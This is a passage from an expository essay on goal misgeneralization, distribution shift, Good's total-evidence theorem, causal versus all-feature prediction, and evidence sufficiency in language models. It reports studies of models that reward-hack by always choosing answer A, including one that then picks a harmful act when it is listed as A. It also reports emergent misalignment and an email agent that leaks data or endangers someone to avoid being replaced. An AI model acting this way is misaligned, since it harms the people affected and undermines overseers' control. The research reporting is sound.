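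They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in the new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Getting stuck or running into monsters would have been a failure of capability instead. The difference matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain the idea.

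Three cues, at least, coincided in those levels: the coin, the wall beside it, and the right-hand direction. Langosco and colleagues separated the last two by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor kept going right and passed through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor had learned to follow the direction and the critic had learned to value the wall, so neither had learned to use the coin, although both learned from the same experience.

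Which goal an agent will follow is hard to predict from the cues alone. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They report that it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents generally followed shape over colour.

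### Can the reward pick out the intended goal?

The coin experiment suggests a general argument:

1. Two goals can earn the same reward in every training episode, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did.
2. The reward is the only evidence about the intended goal that the agent receives.
3. Training therefore has no evidence that favours the intended goal, and which goal the agent acquires depends on something else.

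This is the argument about the ragged outline and the ruler, applied to actions instead of labels. High reward in training does not guarantee that the agent will acquire the right goal, although it may still do so.

The argument depends on the two goals always agreeing in training, and a few exceptions can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for a moved coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin's position varied only within the last 20% of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a way to find useful exceptions automatically, by concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the coin falls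 far short whenever the coin has moved, so it trains more on those levels.

Adding exceptions to the training data does not always work, however. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the August 2026 experiments on text, the researchers added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the model on the other. The model then followed the weaker feature in 69% of cases. Most failures occurred when one feature was much stronger than the other, and they largely involved lying and similar features.

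One can also object that running to the right is a habit and not a goal. Brown and Young's experiments test whether agents at least choose consistently. They trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or first one and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In 89.7% of the pairs held back from the fitting, a single score per object, the same kind of score as the strength of a text feature, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This shows that the choices are consistent, but it doesn't show that the agent represents a goal, and the result comes from one network design in simple mazes.

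The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young liken this to gradient starvation, with the earlier goal as the dominant cue.

### How training enlarges a head start

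If the reward is neutral between two goals, one might expect training to leave their balance alone. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show why it may not. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed *policies*, or ways of responding, and let reinforcement learning change only how often the model uses each. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of two policies that both earn the highest possible average reward r*, and let r̄ be the average reward of the whole mixture. Their equations imply that

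$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)(r^* - \bar r)$$

When two policies tie for the highest reward, the more common one grows faster as long as some other policy earns less. Suppose the model starts by pursuing the coin 20% of the time, running to the end 30% of the time, and doing something useless the rest of the time. By the time the useless behaviour has fallen to 1%, the model runs to the end about 82% of the time and pursues the coin about 17% of the time.

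To show how training can select one policy over another, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions. Because the researchers built the conflict into the model, the result shows that such failures can occur, but not how often.

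### Language models that learn to answer "A"

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) provide a more natural counterpart to the coin in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions, always put the correct answer at option A, and rewarded ten language models for choosing it. A model could therefore earn the reward either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then shuffled the options in 135 new questions.

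Many of the smaller models had learned to answer by position. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for a copy trained on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models avoided this shortcut and stayed accurate. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The training schedule may have favoured the shortcut, because in the first stage the models had to give a letter without writing any reasoning. This makes the problems much harder to solve but does not make it harder to choose A.

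Some models still reached the correct number in their written reasoning but chose A anyway. As in CoinRun, they kept the ability to do the task, but their behaviour served a different goal. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that judged the reasoning found this on 66% of the questions, but an automatic check of the final number found it on only 19%, so its frequency is uncertain.

The habit of choosing A also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the copy trained on shuffled options. When one prompt offered a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples if it was option A and never if it was option B. Further training on shuffled options restored some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

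Position is a crude cue, and developers can remove it by shuffling. A harder case arises when a narrow rule and a broad one both fit the data. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one domain could learn to be harmful there or to be harmful everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) found that the broad rule had a lower loss and was more robust to disturbances, which would explain why models tend to learn it. Experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted that outcome. The model could learn the narrow rule, but only with an extra term in the loss. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this kind of spread is brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the quick recovery largely disappeared when the researchers equalized the lengths of the responses.

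### Earlier training as a tie-breaker

When rewards fit two goals equally well, a language model's pretraining can influence which one it follows, for better or worse. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent in a grid world was drawn to a key that had no use in the task. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

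Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used the same effect deliberately. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, which could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

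The same final training data led to two different goals, which supports the claim that this data could not determine the goal. The experiment also shows that developers can influence which goal a model learns without any examples in which the goals conflict. Li and colleagues applied the method to a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger someone to prevent it. After fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 48% of cases, and training it on the explanatory documents first reduced this to 5%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the documents made almost no difference when the fine-tuning data included enough examples with reasoning, because misbehaviour was then close to zero with or without them.

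## Is it safer to use every useful cue or only the stable ones?

Training can favour a cue because it is strong, simple or familiar from earlier training, but none of these traits makes the cue reliable in a new clinic. Suppose the hospital could choose which cues its classifier uses. It could allow every cue that helps on the archive, including the ruler, or only those that its dermatologists expect to be reliable in every clinic. Philosophers of probability have a general argument for using every helpful cue, and statisticians who study causes have one for using only the stable ones.

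### The argument for using everything

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the *principle of total evidence* in 1947. As Taroni summarizes it, the best probability for a claim takes account of all the available information, subject to cost. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts a challenge that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse could work out one probability of a win from the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another from that fact together with everything else the bettor knows about the race. If a probability is only a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer the second.

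I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page note. He proved that someone who chooses the action with the highest *expected utility* (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) never expects to lose by looking at free evidence first. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of action j if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of an observation. Then

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

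is what action j contributes to expected utility through the cases where the result is $E_k$. Someone who acts without looking has to choose one action for all results, and so expects the maximum over j of the sum over k. Someone who looks can choose the best action for each result. The proof compares the two:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side cannot be smaller, because the person who looks could still take the same action every time. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result. Good added that consulting evidence one already has is a free observation, so the theorem covers Carnap's principle too. Before Good, Frank Ramsey left a similar proof in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

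Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, gives an example with a barometer. It rains on 20% of days. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and going without has a utility of 0 either way. Without a barometer reading, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.2, so it is better to leave it at home. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and the expected utility of carrying the umbrella rises to 2.8. If it has not fallen, the chance is 15% and the expected utility is −0.4. These probabilities are consistent only if the barometer falls on 6.25% of days, so checking it brings an average gain of 0.175 a day.

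Schurz points out that the argument holds for any utilities, and for scored predictions as well as practical actions, so it seems to apply to a classifier. The theorem appears to imply that the hospital should use the ruler if it carries any information that the other cues lack.

### What the theorem assumes

The barometer's owner calculates the gain of 0.175 from their own probabilities, which Schurz assumes to be reliable. Suppose the barometer breaks and now falls on 6.25% of days regardless of the weather. The chance of rain after a fall is then only 20%, and carrying the umbrella on those days lowers the average payoff by 0.0125 a day, though the owner still expects a gain. If the barometer fell only before dry weather, the loss would be five times as large.

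A classifier is in the same position after a distribution shift. It has learned from the archive how likely cancer is when a ruler is present, and it applies that probability in a clinic where the probability is wrong. Good's theorem applies to a reasoner with correct probabilities for that clinic, who would lose nothing by checking for a ruler. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier will benefit from the ruler.

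The evidence must also take almost no effort to collect and list. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, gives the example of being asked how likely a personal acquaintance is to live another fifteen years. We might find it impossible to list everything we know about him. In the hospital's case, a photograph is easy to take, but measuring growth requires a second visit.

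Total evidence does not always require a suspicious cue, because a cue can become irrelevant once other facts are known. In Schurz's example, a woodworking factory is hiring for a job that takes physical strength. An applicant's sex predicts strength on average, but if the factory tests each applicant's strength, sex adds nothing to the prediction of how well they would do the job. Causal theorists say that strength *screens off* sex. If dermatologists laid down rulers only in response to outline, colour and growth, those three signs would screen off the ruler, and the hospital could drop it without losing accuracy. If rulers also reflect something that the input lacks, such as the patient's history, they remain informative in the archive, and the two policies do conflict.

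### Why fewer cues can predict better even without a shift

Good's reasoner already has the probabilities, but a model has to estimate them from examples. Psychologists who study simple rules of thumb have found that ignoring some cues can make predictions more accurate, which they call a *less-is-more effect*. Gigerenzer and Brighton made the best-known case for these effects in 2009. One such rule, take-the-best, checks cues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options. When there are few examples to learn from, it can predict new cases better than methods that weigh every cue.

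The explanation comes from a standard breakdown of a model's average squared error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

*Bias* is the systematic error a model makes when it is too simple to capture the true pattern. *Variance* is the error that comes from chance quirks in the training sample, and *noise* is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Ignoring a useful cue adds bias, but including it adds variance because the model has to estimate one more weight.

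Suppose that a model predicts a number by adding up independent cues, all scaled to have a variance of 1. A cue with a true weight of w would lower the error by w² if the model knew that weight exactly. Estimating the weight from n examples adds an error of about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise. The cue is therefore worth including only if

$$w^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With σ² = 1 and w = 0.1, the cue reduces overall error only when there are more than 100 examples. With 50, it would remove 0.01 of error and add about 0.02. Shrinking the cue's weight instead of dropping the cue would recover part of the benefit.

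This reason for ignoring cues weakens as the data grow. With a million photographs, the hospital could estimate even a small weight well. That weight would still describe only how rulers relate to cancer in the archive, which contains no information about how another clinic uses rulers. Less-is-more effects therefore support simple rules when data are scarce, but they are a poor argument for restricting a large model to stable cues.

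### Three cues after a shift

A small calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that three cues each indicate the right label for 90% of lesions, and that their errors are independent. A model that follows one cue is right 90% of the time. A model that follows the majority is right when at least two cues are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Now suppose one cue falls to chance in a new clinic. A model that relied on that cue alone drops to 50% accuracy. The majority vote is still right 90% of the time, because it is right whenever both of the other cues are right (81% of cases) and in half of the cases where exactly one of them is (half of 18%).

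The result changes if the other cues are shortcuts that fail together. In the table, one cue stays 90% accurate while the accuracy of the other two changes. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Accuracy of the other two cues in the new clinic | Stable cue alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90 | 97.2 |
| 90% and 50% | 90 | 90 |
| 50% and 50% | 90 | 70 |
| 90% and 10% | 90 | 82.8 |
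| 10% and 10% | 90 | 17.2 |

In the last row, both shortcuts have reversed, so they usually indicate the wrong label, and together they outweigh the stable cue. They are still informative, because a model adjusted for the reversal could treat each one as evidence for the opposite label and get back to 97.2%. The loss comes entirely from using the old probabilities. Good's theorem assumes that the probabilities are correct, and the user has to make sure that they are.

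The figures also depend on the cues' errors being independent. If all three cues always agreed on the archive, a majority vote would be no more accurate there than a single cue, and the only reason to use all three would be to protect against one failing later.

### Why causal features are the cautious choice

A hospital that cannot foresee which clinics will use its classifier might prefer the model with the least bad worst case. One theory identifies that model by asking what causes what. A *causal feature* influences the outcome, as sun exposure influences skin cancer. An *anti-causal feature* is one that the outcome influences, as a cancer makes a lesion's outline ragged. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the theory's central result before they test it:

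$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

X stands for the features, Y for the outcome, θ for the model's weights and ℓ for the loss. Q ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by changing the features by any amount without changing the process that generates Y. The supremum is the error under the worst of these distributions. The formula means that weights that reproduce the causal process have the smallest worst-case error.

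When a model adds up weighted features and has the right causal weights, a shift in a cause moves its prediction and the outcome by the same amount, so its error does not change. But if the model also gives a weight w to an effect of the outcome, and something else shifts that effect by t, the prediction shifts by wt while the outcome stays the same. The squared error then grows by (wt)². Because t has no limit, the error can grow without limit unless w is zero, so zero is the only weight on an effect that is safe against every possible shift.

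The theory requires the strong assumptions that the data include every direct cause and that the process that turns causes into outcomes is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect causal relationships to be universal. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

Using only causal cues can also be needlessly strict. The hospital's three medical cues are all effects of the disease, so a purely causal classifier would ignore them and predict cancer from facts such as sun exposure. But a symptom can be stable without being a cause. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. Between two groups of patients, one symptom keeps the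 same relation to the disease and the other shifts by an amount t, as might happen with a symptom that looks different on different skin tones.

In the model, the outcome is a number that can be estimated from the sum of the two causes, from the first symptom, or from the second symptom. The three estimates have independent errors, each with variance 1, so their average has an error variance of 1/3. If one symptom shifts by t, the average shifts by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the mean squared error.

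| Cues the model uses | Error after a shift of t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using every cue is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, using the causes and the stable symptom is best. Using the causes alone is never best, and it does worse than using every cue until t reaches about 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. The purely causal model is the safest choice only for someone who knows nothing about which symptoms are stable and has reason to fear a large shift.

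### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice, using 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as regions of the United States or groups of patients, so that a model can train on some and be tested on others. One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes when the training and test groups differ by race. Another is to predict whether someone voted when the groups differ by region.

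The researchers used existing studies to sort the features for every task. In the diabetes task, they classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. A broader "arguably causal" set also included features that may be causes but could be consequences, such as obesity and exercise. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of both. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, for a total of about half a million models including robustness checks.

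| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in familiar and new domains, all features against causal ones | all features best in 16 of 16 tasks, up to error bars |
| The same, arguably causal features against causal ones | the broader set best in 16 of 16, up to error bars |
| Loss of accuracy in the new domain, all features against causal ones | significantly smaller with all features in 7 of 16 |
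| The same, all features against arguably causal ones | no clear difference in 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones | better accuracy in the new domain in 5 of 5 |

"Up to error bars" means that in some tasks the gap was too small to be certain of its direction. Even so, Nastl and Hardt found no task in which the causal features gave better accuracy in a new domain than all the features did. Causal features had one apparent success, in predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model lost less accuracy because it always predicted the more common outcome.

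The most surprising result is that the anti-causal features improved predictions when the model also had the causal features. By themselves, the anti-causal features did no better than guessing the most common label in the familiar domain, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain, so an auditor who tested each cue on its own would have discarded them.

Features with no causal role helped too. The state where a person lives helped predict high blood pressure in groups with a different body-mass index, perhaps because it reflects income and living conditions. Knowing which hospital a patient was in helped predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Like the hospital's ruler, this feature records how the data arose as much as anything about the patient, but its link to sepsis happened to hold in these domains.

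The strictly causal sets were often very small, which makes the main comparison rather uneven. They had four of the 25 features for diabetes, and five of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. This shows that these features carry little information, but it is weaker evidence about whether the remaining features are stable. The arguably causal sets allow a fairer comparison, and they lost about as much accuracy between domains as the full sets did. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of features per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set.

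The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Models did better in the new domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. The skill is as clear a cause of the student's result as any feature in the study, so the only cue that Nastl and Hardt found to be harmful was a causal one. They cannot explain this finding.

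### Were the shifts too mild?

A defender of causal methods can reply that, in theory, these methods are safe against the worst possible shift, and that moving from one American region to another is not such a shift. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say their results do not contradict the theory but show that its assumptions rarely fit data like theirs. Their own simulations support the reply. They generated artificial data in which some features caused the outcome, some were its effects (anti-causal features) and others were only indirectly linked to it. They trained models on 1,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 more, after shifting one part of the system by zero to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using every feature worked best except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features, in which case using only the causal features worked better.

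They also suggest why using every useful cue works so well under mild shifts. If a new domain contains the same kinds of case in different proportions, and the likely outcome for each kind is unchanged, the best predictor in the old domain is also the best in the new one. This might be true of a clinic with older patients, but not of one that photographs every lesion beside a ruler, because the same photograph implies a different chance of cancer there.

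Strong shifts do occur outside simulations. Nastl and Hardt point to research that suggests causal methods are useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and for predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the patient-record system. Both changes affect how people treat patients or record their data. The ruler cue also depends on these practices, so the 16 datasets are weak evidence that the hospital could safely use it.

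Image research has produced similar results. Several training methods look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain, in the hope that it will hold in new ones. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used seven image collections to compare ordinary training with eight methods for handling new domains, including some of this type. They trained 45,900 networks, keeping one domain hidden each time. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results. On PACS, a collection in four visual styles, its average accuracy was 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published method. Their network was larger than those in most earlier work, which probably explains some of that lead, but every method in their own comparison used the same network.

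Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that domain generalization fails because there are too few training domains. If three training hospitals all used rulers only for suspicious lesions, the ruler would look like a stable cue. Conversely, a method that forces a network to represent images from all three hospitals in the same way can discard information needed at a fourth. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles do better partly because they preserve more of this information.

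Methods that penalize unstable cues help when the shift is strong and can be detected in the training data. They helped on Colored MNIST, where colour predicted the label better in some training sets than in others.

### Choosing with a few labelled examples

The hospital may not have to decide in advance. If the new clinic can confirm the diagnosis for a few of its own lesions, those examples may show which model to trust. Kostin and colleagues worked out how many it needs, for models that add up weighted features to predict a number. Their method goes through these steps:

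1. List the sets of features that might be stable, and add the full set. Train one model on each, using the plentiful data from the original source.
2. Train another model on half of the new clinic's examples alone. Reject every candidate whose predictions differ too much from this model's. If none is left, use the clinic's own model.
3. Use the other half to combine the surviving candidates into one predictor. Reject those that differ too much from the combination, then combine the rest again, and continue until there is nothing more to reject.

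The second step guards against a result much worse than the clinic could have achieved by itself. The third looks for the best candidate, and its success depends on a *margin*. Let $R_Q(h_I)$ be the error at the new clinic of the model that uses the feature set I, and let I* be the best set on the list. The margin is

$$\Delta_I = R_Q(h_I) - R_Q(h_{I^*})$$

If $n_Q$ is the number of labelled examples from the new clinic and $|\mathcal{I}|$ the number of candidates, the method reliably matches a good best candidate when every other candidate satisfies

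$$\Delta_I \gtrsim \frac{\log|\mathcal{I}|}{n_Q}$$

The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from a constant factor". The wrong models must be worse than the right one by a large enough margin to detect with the available examples. Halving that margin doubles the number of examples needed, but doubling the number of candidate models increases it only slightly.

Kostin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. Even with only two candidate models and unlimited source data, a clinic with fewer than about 1/Δ examples of its own cannot reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ. Knowing that one of the models is stable doesn't help if the clinic cannot tell which of the two predicts better on its own data.

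A large shift makes the choice easier, because the error of a model with an unstable feature grows with t². In the skin-cancer model, the margin between using everything and using the causes with the stable symptom is 0.08 when t is 1.5 and 0.83 when t is 3, so the larger shift takes about a tenth as many examples to detect. Near t = 1.2 the two models are equally good, so they can't be told apart, but the choice doesn't matter. Medium shifts are the difficult cases. In simulations with four labelled examples, the method did worse at these shifts than the model with the stable symptom, especially when it had to consider many candidates. With eight examples it came much closer to that model.

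The three-cue calculation shows the same pattern. If nothing has changed, the stable cue and the majority vote disagree on 9% of lesions, and the majority is right in nine out of ten of them. If both shortcuts have reversed, the two disagree on 73% of lesions, and the stable cue is almost always right. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, the clinic would need 32 diagnosed lesions in the first case and three in the second. A few biopsies could therefore prevent the failure in the last row of the earlier table, but they could not settle whether the ruler adds a few points of accuracy.

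The guarantee covers only linear models, and it requires plenty of source data and a minimum number of labelled examples that grows slightly faster than the number of features. That minimum is modest for a table with ten columns but would be large for thousands of features. The list of candidates must also include a good one, and the source data may not be enough to identify it. In the skin-cancer model, suppose that the training data come from two groups of patients who differ only in the first cause. A standard method, which keeps only the features common to every set that looks stable across the groups, would then return that cause alone. The error of a model that uses only that cause grows without limit as the second cause shifts. In an experiment on gene activity, no feature set passed the stability test, so Kostin and colleagues had to consider all 512 possible sets.

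### Facts about the shift that settle the choice

How far the doubtful cues will fall matters more than how many cues the model uses. If there is only one doubtful cue among the three, the majority beats a stable cue alone as long as the doubtful one stays better than chance. If there are two, and both fall to an accuracy of q, the majority is right with probability

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)\times 0.9 = 1.8q - 0.8q^2$$

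The classifier is more accurate than the stable cue alone, which is right 90% of the time, only if q, the accuracy of each shortcut, is above 75%. Two shortcuts that are still right 70% of the time would therefore make the classifier worse than the stable cue alone, even though each remains informative.

Extra cues also protect a classifier best when their failures are unrelated. Rulers and ink marks both come from dermatologists' habits, so both could be missing at a clinic with different habits. Outline and growth depend on different measurements, so a blurred photograph that hides the outline would leave the evidence of growth intact.

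How often bad shifts occur also matters, unless the hospital cares only about the worst case. Suppose a share π of future clinics reverse both shortcuts and the rest resemble the archive. The majority vote's average accuracy is then 97.2% minus 80π percentage points, which falls below 90% once π exceeds 9%. An average may be the wrong standard for cancer, though, because patients at a clinic where the classifier is right 17% of the time gain nothing from its better results elsewhere.

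This assumes that the hospital can tell which cue is stable. If one of the three cues will fall to chance and nobody knows which, a model that uses a single cue picked at random has an expected accuracy of 77%, against 90% for a majority vote of all three. Narrow use is safer only when someone has good grounds for choosing the cue, and Kostin and colleagues note that source data alone cannot show that a feature will be stable in the target, however much data there is. The hospital would learn more about the ruler cue by asking the new clinic when its staff put a ruler in the picture than from another ten thousand photographs in its own archive.

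## Do language models use all the evidence in the documents they are given?

Documents often divide the support for an answer between passages, so that no passage is enough alone, unlike the hospital's medical signs, which each support the diagnosis separately. For example, a reader who wants to know when a film director's mother died may need one passage that names the mother and another that gives the date of her death. Researchers call this a *multi-hop question* because the reader has to go from one passage to the next. For a reader who knows nothing else about the family, the only sufficient subset contains both passages.

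A language model can often answer such a question from one passage. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, note that many questions in HotpotQA, a standard multi-hop collection, turned out to need only one passage. If the documents contain only one date of death, a model can return it without finding out whose it is. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, cite an estimate that 5–20% of the questions in some reading-comprehension datasets have only one possible answer in the passage, such as a "when" question about a passage with one date. A model may also have learned a direct association between the director and the date. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which performance fell to about a third without such associations.

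A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used every passage. Researchers can learn more by removing a passage that the answer depends on. The deletion scores described earlier measure how far a model's confidence falls. Here, researchers can also check whether the model correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient.

### Fact-checkers with missing evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) ran this test on three small language models they had trained to check claims against sentences from Wikipedia. One claim was that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. One sentence of the evidence attributes the album to Pink Floyd, and another gives 1965 as the year the band formed. A reader with only the first sentence could not refute the claim unless they already knew the band's history.

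The researchers started with claims that all three models had judged correctly, then removed whole sentences or optional phrases from the evidence. Of 1,000 selected cases where all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, human annotators judged it insufficient in 430 (43%). In another 1,000 cases, all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. So when the models agreed, they rarely classified sufficient evidence as insufficient, but they often failed to detect that necessary information was missing. The 43% is not an overall error rate, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of cases where the models agreed and disagreed.

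The models had more trouble noticing missing sentences than missing phrases. When they agreed that the evidence was still sufficient, they were wrong in 69% of the cases with a missing sentence and 26% of those with a missing phrase. They did worst on HoVer, a collection whose claims need two to four sentences from different articles. Among missing phrases, they detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial phrase only 21% of the time. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on facts from their earlier training. Adding examples with missing evidence to the training data improved detection considerably. On HoVer, it raised one model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 58 to 75, and the model also became slightly better at ordinary fact-checking.

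Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, left the evidence complete and shortened the claim instead. They removed words and word fragments one by one, least important first, until the answer changed. One model judged "Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great" to be true with a confidence of 0.998, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.991 when only "otle tut" remained. In a collection of claims about COVID-19, false claims could be cut from about 20 fragments to three on average without changing the answer, while true ones could be cut only to about 12. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi suggest this happens because people or programs usually make false claims by altering true ones, which leaves telltale wording.

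Better-calibrated models behaved in the same way, which suggests that overconfidence was not the cause. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. One training method more than halved the calibration error on the COVID-19 claims, yet the model needed slightly fewer words than before. Training the models to be unsure about fragments made them need more words, but it generally gave worse calibration than applying the same methods to whole claims.

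### Does confidence follow the decisive passage?

Good calibration over a whole dataset is compatible with ignoring what is missing from a particular document. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested newer and larger models for this problem by varying the evidence for each question. The study used medical cases and multi-hop questions that need three passages, and its method has four steps:

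1. Make several versions of each question with different evidence. For the multi-hop questions, these contain none, one, two or all three of the needed passages. Related but unhelpful passages fill the gaps, so that the model always gets three passages, except in a version with the question alone.
2. Have the model answer each version ten times. The share of correct answers is its success rate.
3. Ask the model, before it answers, whether it has enough information to answer now or should seek more. The probability it gives to "answer now" is its raw confidence.
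4. Train a copy of the model to make this probability match the success rate across all the versions.

In some questions, each passage contains the name needed to look up the next. When a model had the first two passages of such a question but not the last, its raw confidence was 0.71, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence on the same evidence was 0.16, and it rose when the model was given the last passage.

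Raw confidence increased with each relevant passage, but the success rate stayed near zero until the last passage appeared, because that passage contains the answer. Li and colleagues also compared versions with exactly two of the three needed passages. Raw confidence was similar whichever passage was missing, while trained confidence was low only when the last one was missing. An agent that decides when to stop searching needs trained confidence. With raw confidence, it might stop after two passages because it has found a lot of relevant text.

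The models often answered correctly with the last passage and only one of the other two, so they did not always need the whole chain. Li and colleagues count such evidence as sufficient because they call evidence sufficient if the model can use it, along with what it already knows, to answer correctly. The trained confidence therefore predicts whether the model will answer correctly, which it can do even when the documents do not prove the answer.

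A short formula explains why ordinary calibration misses this problem. Let c be the model's confidence and p its true chance of success on one version of a question. Question i has mᵢ versions, and a bar denotes an average over them. For two versions s and t, δₛₜ is the change in confidence from s to t minus the change in the chance of success. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(\bar c_i-\bar p_i)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{2m_i^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2\Big]$$

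The first term on the right is the error in judging how hard each question is overall, and the second is the error in adjusting confidence to the evidence. Suppose a model succeeds 6% of the time without the last passage and 94% of the time with it. If its confidence is always 50%, it is perfectly calibrated on average and the first term is zero. The second term is 0.44², or about 0.19, because its confidence doesn't change when the passage is added.

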